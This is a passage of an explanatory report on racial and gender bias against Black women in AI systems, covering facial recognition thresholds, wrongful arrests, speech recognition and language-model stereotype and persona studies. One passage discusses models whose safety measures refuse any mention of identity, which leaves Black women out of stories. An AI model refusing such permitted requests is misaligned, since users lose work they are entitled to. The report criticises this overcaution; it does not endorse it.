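According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before publication, and their council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The council reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator learned of the bias only about a week before publication, a delay that its deputy commissioner called disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

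The forces' complaint had substance, because the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 percent at the higher threshold. In a statement published by DESIblitz, the police chiefs' lead for the database said that they had not taken the decision to go back to the lower threshold lightly and had made it to protect the public. A detective with a blurred picture of a violent man might well accept some false leads to get the right one.

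The case for the lower threshold depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, and nobody has published that figure. In the laboratory, even the strictest setting in the table found 91.9 percent of the people who were there. Matches may have fallen much more steeply in real searches because pictures from security cameras are worse than the volunteers' photographs, so true matches score lower and a high threshold discards them. Or many of the returned faces may have been the wrong people. A police force could find out by counting how often each setting returned the person responsible in solved cases.

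Officials defend the lower setting by saying that people check the results. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and both should look for other evidence before they act. The laboratory did not test these checks. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

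A later inspection supports some of that criticism. The government asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate reported in November 2026 that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on a potential match without enough further checks, and that police did not always record their use of the system. It counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74 percent returned at least one possible match. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but that is weak evidence that there were none if some forces kept no record of why a person became a suspect.

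### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia and expected to start using it in 2026. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that every true match scored at least 3,981 on the product's scale, and no false match scored more than 3,051. Any threshold between those two scores therefore produced no errors for Black women or anyone else.

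Outside that range, error rates were again highest for Black women. When the laboratory lowered the threshold until 5 percent of all searches for absent people returned somebody, the rate was 9.1 percent for Black women, 3.6 percent for Black men and 3.2 percent for white women, but these differences were not statistically significant. When the laboratory raised the threshold until the software missed 5 percent of the people it should have found, the software missed 9.8 percent of Black women and 4.7 percent of Black men, a statistically significant difference. Cognitec's software had missed Black men most often.

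The perfect score is encouraging, but a test of 60 Black women cannot establish that the error rate is zero. The system might still make errors for up to about 5 percent of similar women. The laboratory also found the ideal range using the same photographs it used to calculate the score. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so each face has many more chances to resemble a stranger's, and real pictures are often of lower quality. The National Physical Laboratory notes that scores shift with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold.

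The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test states that evidence from the laboratory and elsewhere will guide the recommended settings, and that the police can later consider changing them as a matter of operational policy. The police could then lower the threshold again under the same pressure for more leads.

Outside supervision may make this harder to do quietly. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reported that the data protection regulator called on police in August 2026 to follow its recommendations on facial recognition. In November, the government announced in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that it would legislate for an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Requiring police forces to publish their threshold and the error rates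 for each subgroup at that threshold would settle much of the present argument.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition programs also make more mistakes with Black speakers, but here Black men fare worse than Black women. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in a careful human transcript. A rate of 0.30 means roughly 30 mistakes for every 100 words spoken.

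Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on about 20 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by the speakers' age and sex. The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

| Average word error rate | Women | Men |
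|---|---|---|
| Black speakers | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| White speakers | 0.17 | 0.21 |

All five speech recognition products did worse with Black speakers. Black women had about 13 more errors per 100 words than white women, and Black men about 20 more than white men. An error rate of 30 per 100 words is enough to make dictation tiresome or garble a medical note.

Koenecke and colleagues also compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The programs still made more errors with the Black speakers, so unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation. The programs were worse at recognising the sounds, probably because they were trained on too few recordings of Black Americans. Errors also rose with the number of features of African American English a speaker used. If the men in the sample used more of these features than the women, that would help to explain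 why the programs made more errors with the men.

The interviews came from a few places, and the Black and white speakers mostly lived in different ones, so regional accents may account for part of the gap. The companies have also replaced the products that Koenecke and colleagues tested. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Chunxi Liu and colleagues (2021) tested several newer models on a large collection of recorded conversations. Every model, including one trained on far more speech than the others, made significantly more errors for some groups in at least some comparisons by gender or skin tone.

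## Case reports: false matches, refusals and fabricated images

Error rates measure only how often software is wrong on a set of test photographs. Court files and news reports can sometimes show what happens when a police officer or a shop employee acts on a wrong result. The fullest account concerns Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant.

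### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

On 29 January 2023, a man told Detroit police that a gunman had robbed him and driven off in his car. He had spent part of the day with a woman he did not know, and police came to suspect her of helping the robber. The man described her as Black and slim, about 5 feet 4 inches tall, with long brown and blond hair. The next day, a camera at a petrol station filmed a woman handing in his stolen phone. LaShauntia Oliver, the officer in charge, thought the woman in the video fitted the description and sent stills to a police intelligence unit for a face recognition search.

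Judge Judith Levy set out what happened next in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025):

- On 2 February, the search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to one, Woodruff. An analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it.
- On 3 February, another detective included Woodruff in a photo line-up, using a police photograph from 2015 that was not the one the search had found. The victim picked her.
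- On 4 February, Oliver requested an arrest warrant. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it.
- On 16 February, officers arrested Woodruff.
- On 7 March, the court dismissed the charges.

The still was of poor quality, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The evidence did not show how the investigator got from 73 candidates to one. The real suspect may not have been in the database. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, told the court that Detroit's database held only Michigan arrest photographs. If so, and if the woman in the still had never been arrested in Michigan, all 73 candidates were wrong.

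Police also had another lead. On the day of the search, they arrested a man driving the stolen car. He recognised the woman in the picture as "Trinidad" and said they were Facebook friends. The victim gave the same name that day.

Before she requested the warrant, Oliver read Woodruff's criminal record, which mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm. Oliver had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. Oliver learned of the pregnancy only after Woodruff was in custody, and realised at once that police had the wrong person. By her own account, she told a superior, tried to reach the prosecutors and told the magistrate, who replied that Oliver needed a prosecutor or a judge to dismiss the warrant.

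Woodruff had contractions in custody. Police released her that evening, and a hospital treated her until about three in the morning. Two days after the arrest, Oliver applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records and did not mention the pregnancy in the application. A judge signed the warrant, but according to Oliver, police never carried out the search.

### Why Woodruff lost her lawsuit

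Woodruff sued the city and Oliver. The city left the case by agreement in November 2024, and Levy ruled for Oliver on 5 August 2025. An officer who arrests someone under a magistrate's warrant normally has a complete defence. To overcome it, Woodruff had to prove that Oliver made false statements or left out important facts, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth.

Levy found no such proof. Another detective had chosen the old photograph, and Oliver had not known about the pregnancy when she wrote the request. Leaving out the tattoo may have been negligent, but the record did not give its size, and it might have been too small or faded to show on the video. Woodruff also argued that a short visit to her home would have cleared her. Levy replied that this was a complaint about the investigation, and that the legal test concerns what the officer wrote in the warrant request.

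The ruling does not settle whether police may rely on a face match in this way. The ACLU argued as an outside party that the match tainted the line-up, but Woodruff's lawyer declined to adopt the argument, so Levy did not decide it. She suggested the argument was compelling and called the arrest troubling. She also thought Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law had already clearly forbidden what they did. Nobody had shown her an earlier case that would have warned Oliver.

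Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal, according to Michigan Public (2025), a radio network. Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling, but the two sides had not agreed. The city had paid $300,000 the year before to a man police had wrongly accused of shoplifting after a face match.

### What a line-up adds to a face match

The victim's choice of Woodruff was weaker evidence than an independent confirmation of the match, because the software had picked her out for looking like the woman in the video. Anyone who remembered that woman was likely to choose the person in the line-up who most resembled her.

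A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit out of a line-up 60 percent of the time, and pick an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to her 10 percent of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, so a detective who began with even odds could be 86 percent sure of her guilt. But if software found the innocent suspect because she looks like the culprit, witnesses might pick her 40 percent of the time. A pick would then be only one and a half times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and the detective should be only 60 percent sure.

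Such line-ups have led to at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States, according to Yu and Wessler's April 2026 ACLU article, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Detroit's police leaders defended the software and blamed the detective's handling of the line-up, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The software and the detective could both have been at fault, since a careful line-up matters most when the software has supplied a lookalike.

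Detroit police may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up. Indiana has a similar state law. Under the Detroit rule, Oliver would have needed independent evidence against Woodruff, and looking for it might well have revealed her pregnancy.

### Refusals by businesses

A private business can act on a facial recognition match without a magistrate's approval. In July 2021, a system at Riverside Arena, a skating rink in Livonia, Michigan, scanned the face of Lamya Robinson, a 14-year-old Black girl who had gone there to meet friends. Staff told her she could not come in because she had been in a brawl there in March, but she said she had never been to the rink. They made her leave, and she was outside alone at night until a cousin she had phoned offered to come, according to her family's account in FOX 2's *Black teen kicked out of skating rink*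 and Michigan Public's *Young Black girl says facial recognition software mistake barred her* (2021).

The rink said in a statement that the software "had her daughter at a 97 percent match". It said a manager had asked Robinson's mother to call back during the week. The rink described this as its usual process, because the queue could be long and it was hard to investigate while the system was running. It apologised "if there was a mistake".

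The 97 percent was probably a similarity score, not the chance that the two pictures showed the same girl. That chance also depends on how many people the system scans. Suppose a rink has 2,000 visitors in a month, including one it has banned, and the software wrongly flags one innocent visitor in a thousand. The software would produce about two false alerts and at most one correct one, so most of the people staff turned away would be innocent.

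Nobody outside the rink tested the match. The only evidence that it was wrong is the family's account, which the rink neither accepted nor denied. Robinson's parents said they were considering legal action. The rink's procedure was still weak, because staff acted on the score at the door and left any checking for later in the week. Robinson missed an evening with her friends and, more seriously, was put at risk by being sent out alone at night.

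One refusal cannot show whether a business treats a whole group worse, but a regulator can investigate further because it can demand the company's records. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition. *Facial recognition systems*, part of the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of reported failures, has a December 2023 entry on the chain, under a headline about systems that disproportionately misidentified minority shoppers as shoplifters. The category "minority shoppers" would hide any difference between Black women and Black men.

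Software can also keep people out of homes. Mary Louis sued SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, and the case settled in 2024 without a verdict on whether the score discriminated.

### False matches of people from other groups

Police have also jailed white people after false matches, some for far longer than Woodruff.

| Person | Arrest | Time in custody | Evidence against the match | Latest status |
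|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, June 2021 | Six months | She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, where the crimes took place | Last charges dismissed in December 2021; asked three police departments for apologies in April 2026 |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, August 2024 | One night | He lived more than 300 miles away, and licence plate readers had no record of his car nearby | Sued in June 2026 |
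| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, July 2025 | More than five months | Bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the North Dakota crimes | Sued for $10 million in September 2026 |

Williams, whom Yu and Wessler describe as white, became a suspect in three counties because of one face recognition search. A woman had impersonated customers at several Maryland banks and withdrawn their money. A bank investigator sent her picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition. Police in the other two heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county, so the original guess looked like an established fact.

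The detective in the first county also did not mention the software in his warrant application, according to the ACLU of Maryland. He wrote that police had "identified" Williams and that he had confirmed this by comparing photographs. That comparison had the same weakness as Woodruff's line-up.

Dillon's case is closer to Woodruff's. A sheriff's employee ran grainy pictures of a man suspected of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's through facial recognition, and a restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up. Police did not tell the court that another employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Dillon is white (Biometric Update, *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*).

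In Lipps's case, the software searched for a match to the photograph on a fake identity card that the thief had used. An investigator in West Fargo ran the search, and a detective in neighbouring Fargo requested the warrant. The lawsuit says that the woman in the security video differed from Lipps in build, features and tattoos. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) also reports that Tennessee held her for several months while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. The false match may therefore not account for all of her time in jail.

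These accounts come mostly from the people arrested and their lawyers, and courts have not yet tested many of the details. No one disputes that prosecutors or courts dropped the charges in all three cases.

### How common such arrests are, and whether race explains them

Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after false matches. By June 2026, the ACLU counted 15. These figures are minimums, because Williams was added to the list almost five years after her arrest, and the list does not include a man who was arrested by Kentucky police in 2024 and has since sued.

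Many people may never find out that face recognition software led police to them. In an Ohio case, a detective told a judge that police had "received an identification" of the suspect and did not mention face recognition. The defendant could object only because the prosecutor later disclosed its use. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in the appeal, cites Washington Post reporting based on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations involving face recognition, obtained from police departments in 15 states. The newspaper found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software.

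Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not be enough to calculate a rate, which also requires the number of searches and how many led to an arrest of any kind. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5% of the total if police had made 1,000 arrests after face searches, but 0.015% if they had made 100,000.

The list is also weak evidence about race. When Woodruff sued in 2023, she was the sixth person to report such an arrest and the first woman, and all six were Black, according to the ACLU. Most of the people now on the list are Black, but several are white. The ACLU connects the pattern to higher false match rates for people of colour. That is plausible given the government tests, but the list cannot separate this cause from others. Police may also search more often for Black suspects, use databases in which Black people are overrepresented, or check a match less carefully when the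 suspect is Black.

Only three of the 14 are women, although tests have generally found more false matches among women than among men. One likely reason so few are women is that police look for men more often.

Woodruff's own case can't show that race and gender caused the error either. Police were looking for a Black woman, so almost anyone the software wrongly suggested would have been a Black woman too. Finding out whether her race and sex made a false match more likely would require a test like the British laboratory's, using Detroit's software and equally poor pictures. The case does establish the sequence of decisions that led to the jailing of Woodruff, one of 73 candidates, and the points at which somebody could have stopped it.

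### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky addressed the question Levy had left open, at least for cases where a match is the only evidence police have. Alain Vizcay Osorio had spent time in jail on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, and accused him of relying solely on face recognition.

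Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also found good reason to believe that the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. Kilmer does not have qualified immunity at this stage.

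This is not a final judgment, and Osorio still has to prove his case. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's version of the facts is true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

The ruling might not have helped Woodruff. Oliver could have argued that the victim's choice corroborated the match, and a court would have had to decide whether a line-up counts as corroboration when the software has supplied a lookalike. Many of the known cases depend on that question. The ruling may still matter for immunity. Levy had seen no earlier case that would have warned Oliver, and later plaintiffs can now cite this one, although a single trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

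### Fabricated images

In 2025 and 2026, people also circulated AI-made videos that caricatured Black women, and some viewers mistook such videos for real news. Other people altered or sexualised pictures of real, named Black women.

Unlike false matches, which are errors, fabricated images are usually made at someone's request. Responsibility starts with that person, and may extend to the company whose software accepted the request and the platform that spread the result. If the woman in a clip is invented, usually no individual can complain, and the harm is representational because viewers see another Black woman who fits the stereotype, and some believe she exists. If the image depicts a real woman, she may also lose work, privacy or safety, and may have to convince strangers that it is fake.

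A saved copy of a clip proves what it showed, but not who made it or how many people believed it. View counts do not measure belief either, because some viewers know that the clip is fake. A saved copy also cannot show whether the software would have produced the same caricature for someone who had not asked for one, which researchers can find out only through a controlled test in which they choose the requests.

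## Language models: how Black women are described

The two main ways to measure how a language model portrays Black women are to examine which words it represents internally as similar and to analyse the text it writes. Researchers can choose what to ask a model and repeat the request thousands of times, so the results show the model's tendencies and not just what one user asked for. Most of the detailed results concern models from 2023 or earlier.

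### How an association test works

A language model represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If a model learned from text that often calls Black women angry, Black women's names may be closer to "angry" than white women's names are.

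The word embedding association test, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, puts a number on this. A researcher picks two groups of names and two sets of descriptive words, called attribute sets. With angry words and calm words as the attribute sets, each name gets a score:

score = mean similarity to the angry words − mean similarity to the calm words

The effect size then compares the two groups of names:

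effect size = (mean score of group 1 − mean score of group 2) ÷ standard deviation of all the scores

Here is an invented example with two names in each group.

| Name | Mean similarity to angry words | Mean similarity to calm words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latisha | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tia | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Katie | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Nancy | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The mean score is 0.15 for the Black women's names and −0.05 for the white women's, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.13, so the effect size is about 1.5. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large.

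The effect size reflects how consistently the groups differ, not how strong the association is. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.5. To test whether chance could explain a result, researchers shuffle the names between the groups and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. There are only six ways to split four names evenly between the two groups, so this example could never be statistically significant, but real tests use longer lists.

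### The angry Black woman test

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, used this method to test seven systems for the Sapphire stereotype. They took Black and white women's names from Sweeney's study of arrest adverts and compared how close the names were to adjectives from a discussion of the stereotype and to their opposites. They tested the names alone and in short sentences such as "This is [name]".

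Three systems clearly associated the Black women's names with the stereotype, with effect sizes of 1.10 to 1.57 for names alone and 0.62 to 1.05 for sentences. BERT and GPT, two of the newer models at the time, had effect sizes close to zero or slightly negative. Since the test compared Black women only with white women, a positive result could reflect a stereotype about Black people in general.

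*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) added the missing comparisons between white men's names and those of Black men, white women and Black women, using pleasant and unpleasant words. In all but one case where the effect for Black women was statistically significant, it was larger than the matching effects for both Black men and white women. Race mattered more than gender: nine of the comparisons between white and Black men were significant, but only two of those between white men and white women. The larger effects for Black women might be the sum of the race and gender effects, so they do not establish a bias specific to Black women.

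These scores can be unstable. For the large version of BERT, May and colleagues reported an effect size of −0.32 on the angry Black woman test with names alone. Tan and Celis, who worked from the same code, reported 1.69. In BERT's sentence results, May and colleagues also found that men were strongly linked with maths and women with the arts, but they found no significant link when they replaced maths with science, even though such similar tests should give similar results. They concluded that a positive result may not hold beyond the particular words tested, and that a negative result does not show that a model is free of bias.

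### Stereotypes of Black women alone

Some stereotypes attach to Black women but not to women or Black people in general. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, call these associations emergent and built a procedure to find them in embeddings learned from a large crawl of the web. The procedure picks out words that lie closer to Black women's names than to other groups' names, then discards any also associated with women or Black people as a whole.

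They checked the procedure against 98 words, including stereotypes that people had listed in an earlier survey. Nine of these were emergent stereotypes of Black women, among them "aggressive", "promiscuous", "unfeminine", "overweight" and "confident". People also listed "loud" and "unintelligent" for Black women, but not only for them. The procedure classified 84.7 percent of the words correctly. Rejecting all 98 words would have been right 91 percent of the time, because only nine were emergent stereotypes.

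Their test of four language models is better evidence. They drew 10,000 combinations of contexts from Reddit comments and measured whether women's names were closer to the emergent stereotypes and white men's names to stereotypes of white men.

| Effect size compared with white men | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.25 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| Mexican American women | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.16 | −0.32 |

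The associations were strong in ELMo, moderate to strong in BERT and weak or absent in the other two. Mexican American women had the higher score in three of the four models. Guo and Caliskan suggest that GPT-2 scores low because it fits each word's embedding so closely to the surrounding sentence that general stereotypes have less effect.

A model can also fail to associate Black women fully with either women or Black people. *Unequal Representations* (Lepori, 2020) tested whether word embeddings linked words such as "woman" more closely to Black women's names or to white women's. In GloVe, an older set of embeddings, the fit was 0.09 for a pattern linking these words only to Black women's names and 0.67 for one linking them only to white women's names. In a similar test, words for Blackness, mostly the names of African and Caribbean countries, fitted Black men's names better than Black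 women's (0.30 against 0.17). Tests of BERT with phrases such as "Black woman" had the same two results, but with smaller gaps.

This closely matches the pattern Crenshaw described in American courts. Names are an imperfect stand-in for race, though, because people also read them as signs of education and class.

### Whether associations predict behaviour

The main objection to association tests is that people using a chatbot don't see its embeddings. May and colleagues themselves acknowledge that if cosine similarity is a poor measure of similarity in newer models, the biases it reveals may not appear in a product. They suggest measuring bias in the finished application instead.

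The objection is strong for chatbots. A company can train a model not to write insults without removing the association behind them, so an association test score does not establish whether users will see the stereotype. The objection is weaker for programs that use similarity directly, such as one that ranks job applications by how close their embeddings are to that of an advert, because an unwanted association could change the ranking. For chatbots, association tests are mainly evidence of what a model has learned from its training text. Finding out how that affects its behaviour requires examining what it writes, or the decisions it makes about people with different names.

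### Descriptions written on request

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,700 short self-portraits with requests such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Each model wrote 90 portraits for every combination of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders.

The title refers to the idea from linguistics that speakers tend to leave the group they regard as normal unlabelled, or unmarked, and to label everyone else. An American news story, for example, might call a white lawyer "a lawyer" and a Black lawyer "a Black lawyer". The researchers treated white people and men as the unmarked groups. They looked for words that were significantly more common in portraits of Black women than in both portraits of white people and portraits of men. This method needs no predefined list of stereotypes.

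The words that distinguished Black women included "beautiful", "strength", "resilience", "grace", "braids", "curls" and "crown". One GPT-4 portrait describes a Black woman whose eyes sparkle with "unspoken strength and resilience" and whose hair is "a riot of textured coils". A portrait of a white man mentions pale skin that reddens if he forgets his sunscreen.

None of the most distinctive words for any group was negative. The portraits averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Words such as "violent", "lazy" and "ghetto", which appear on a published list of stereotypes of Black people, never occurred.

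Praise can still be a stereotype if a model uses it mostly for one group. "Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in portraits of Black women and other women of colour. Resilience implies hardship, so a model that keeps attributing it to Black women presents hardship as normal for them, and as something for them to endure rather than for others to remove. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the "strong Black woman" ideal to psychological distress and poor health. That research concerns social expectations, so it does not show that reading these portraits harms anyone.

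Replacing a stereotype with its opposite can have a similar effect. In GPT-3.5's output, the words "leader" and "powerful" were distinctive only of descriptions of Black people. The researchers suggest this may be a side effect of efforts to reduce bias, since a writer who takes a group's power for granted has no reason to mention it.

Some Black women describe themselves as strong, and word counts don't show whether they would find these portraits flattering, insulting or dull. In *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 studies and found that the field concentrates on technical detection of bias. They argue that this reduces Blackness to measurable variables. The criticism applies here because the counts establish that the portraits differ, but the judgement that "resilience" is harmful comes from social research and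 the researchers' own reading.

Cheng and colleagues also asked for 30 stories about each of the 15 groups. Apart from explicit labels, the only distinctive words in stories about the unmarked groups were "town" and "shop". Stories about the other groups, especially women of colour, featured "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard".

### Stories with identities left open

Most people who ask for a story don't specify a character's race. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships, using requests that left race and gender open. They generated the stories with ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. Half of the requests were neutral, such as one for a story about two people on a date. The other half gave one character a stronger position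 than the other, such as a star student who helps a struggling one.

The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names. If 86 percent of Florida voters named Amari are Black, each character with that name counted as 0.86 of a Black character. In the neutral stories, white characters made up 71 to 84 percent of characters, depending on the model and topic. Every other racial group made up a smaller share of characters than of the American population.

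The next table shows the number of characters with some of the most common names that strongly suggest one race. Each cell gives the number in neutral stories, then in the stronger role, then in the weaker role.

| Name | Work | School | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amari (Black, female) | 0 / 0 / 1 | 176 / 1,251 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Jamal (Black, male) | 1 / 1 / 154 | 9 / 40 / 211 | 3 / 10 / 36 |
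| Maria (Latina) | 696 / 333 / 4,087 | 550 / 364 / 13,580 | 329 / 1,561 / 2,439 |
| Sarah (white, female) | 8,731 / 6,822 / 5,193 | 11,699 / 10,925 / 5,939 | 13,513 / 12,072 / 7,563 |

Amari was the most common woman's or girl's name strongly associated with Black people. It appeared once in 150,000 work stories and never in 200,000 relationship stories, where Sarah appeared more than 33,000 times. Jamal appeared in work stories, but nearly always as the person who needed help. In one Claude 2.0 story, a social worker called Sara rescues Jamal, an unemployed father of three.

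Amari appeared as a star student 1,251 times, but only in stories by PaLM 2, which tended to repeat that name. Across a wider range of names, Shieh and colleagues found that nearly all the models placed Black women and girls in weaker roles more often than in stronger ones. The most extreme ratio was for Latino boys, who were about 1,300 times as likely to be struggling students as star students in Claude 2.0's stories. Ratios that large need caution because a few extra stories can change them greatly when a group hardly ever appears in one of the roles.

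A reader would find few signs that any character in the stories was a Black woman. The near-absence of Amari does not mean that the stories contain almost no Black women, since many have names like Sarah. Amari may be rare partly because these models favour the most typical names. A model that usually picks the likeliest name will leave out most minority names, even if it has learned accurately how common they are.

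Devinney, Björklund and Björklund analysed model-written narratives in Swedish and English in *We Don't Talk About That* and found that the models often treated dominant identities as the default. This imbalance may begin in the training text. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, a study of race, gender and class in English, found that powerful groups dominate the language while subordinate groups are relatively invisible.

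### What safety training has changed

Companies now give chatbots further training, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The clearest sign of its effect is the lack of insults in the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 portraits. OpenAI has not published enough about its methods to confirm the cause, but its published guide for raters provides some evidence. According to Cheng and colleagues, the guide's closest criterion to stereotyping was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". That criterion would not rule out a portrait that calls every Black woman strong and beautiful.

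Safety training does not explain every improvement. GPT-2 scored near zero on Guo and Caliskan's test before such training was routine. *Bias of AI-generated content* compared model-written news with articles from The New York Times and Reuters, measuring how far the balance of words about white, Black and Asian people differed. The average difference fell from 40 percentage points for GPT-2 to 24 for the largest GPT-3 model tested, and to 23 for ChatGPT, which was trained on human feedback. Most of the improvement therefore came before that training. These figures cover race but not gender, so they do not measure how the models described Black women in particular.

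The 2023 models still produced flattering but uniform descriptions and omissions, and some safety measures could make the omissions worse. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model should sometimes refuse to write a portrait of a demographic group, because it cannot do so without stereotyping. Devinney and colleagues found that safety measures may treat any discussion of identity as inappropriate. It is reasonable for a model to refuse to describe "a typical Black woman", but if it also refuses requests to include a Black woman in a story, it avoids stereotyping Black women by leaving them out.

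### Giving newer models a persona

In a newer kind of test, researchers tell a model to answer as a particular person. For *Invisible Influences*, Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3n six personas, including a disabled Black woman working in corporate America. They asked five questions, such as what makes someone suitable for leadership, with each persona and without one, then scored the answers using association tests.

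The Black woman persona changed the average score of every model. The change was largest for DeepSeek-R1 (−0.158) and GPT-4o (−0.135), and smallest for Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.046) and Llama 4 (−0.037). It is unclear whether these changes were improvements, because negative scores indicate less stereotyping in the paper's introduction but more in its results section. For example, GPT-4o's score of −0.502 on questions about gender, race and public health counts as "anti-stereotypical" in the introduction and as strong stereotyping in the results.

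The scores also came from the embeddings of other, older models, so they have the problems that May and colleagues described. The personas did not include a disabled white woman, a disabled Black man or a non-disabled Black woman, so the study cannot separate the effects of race, gender and disability. The researchers finished testing in July 2025, before the release of GPT-5, and their results cannot show how later models portray Black women.

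## Name-swap experiments in hiring and advice

A model may use stereotypes when describing Black women yet score their job applications fairly, or the reverse. Researchers test for unfair treatment with name-swap experiments, in which they give a model the same text many times, changing only the name, and compare the answers. Names associated with Black women did worst in one large experiment and best in another. Tests of the newest models have mostly found small differences or none.

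### How the experiments work

The method is older than language models. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Another team later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

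To test a model for bias, a researcher gives it the same résumé under different names and asks for a score or a decision each time. The names are ones that people strongly associate with a particular race and gender, such as Lakisha, Jamal, Emily and Matthew. The researcher repeats each request because the answer can vary. Any difference between the group averages must then come from the names or from chance.

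Each group needs several names. If Lakisha were the only Black woman's name, the researcher could not tell a reaction to Black women from a reaction to that one name. The researcher also needs to know how often the model's answer changes when the same request is repeated. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical AI agent acted differently in 8.7 percent of pairs of identical requests. Changing the name and seeing 8 percent of that agent's decisions change would therefore not have been evidence of bias.

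To find out whether race affects women differently from men, a researcher has to compare four groups:

extra effect for Black women = (Black women − white women) − (Black men − white men)

A result of zero means that race makes the same difference for women as for men. Black women can still have the lowest average if the model marks down both women and Black people.

### Ranking résumés by similarity

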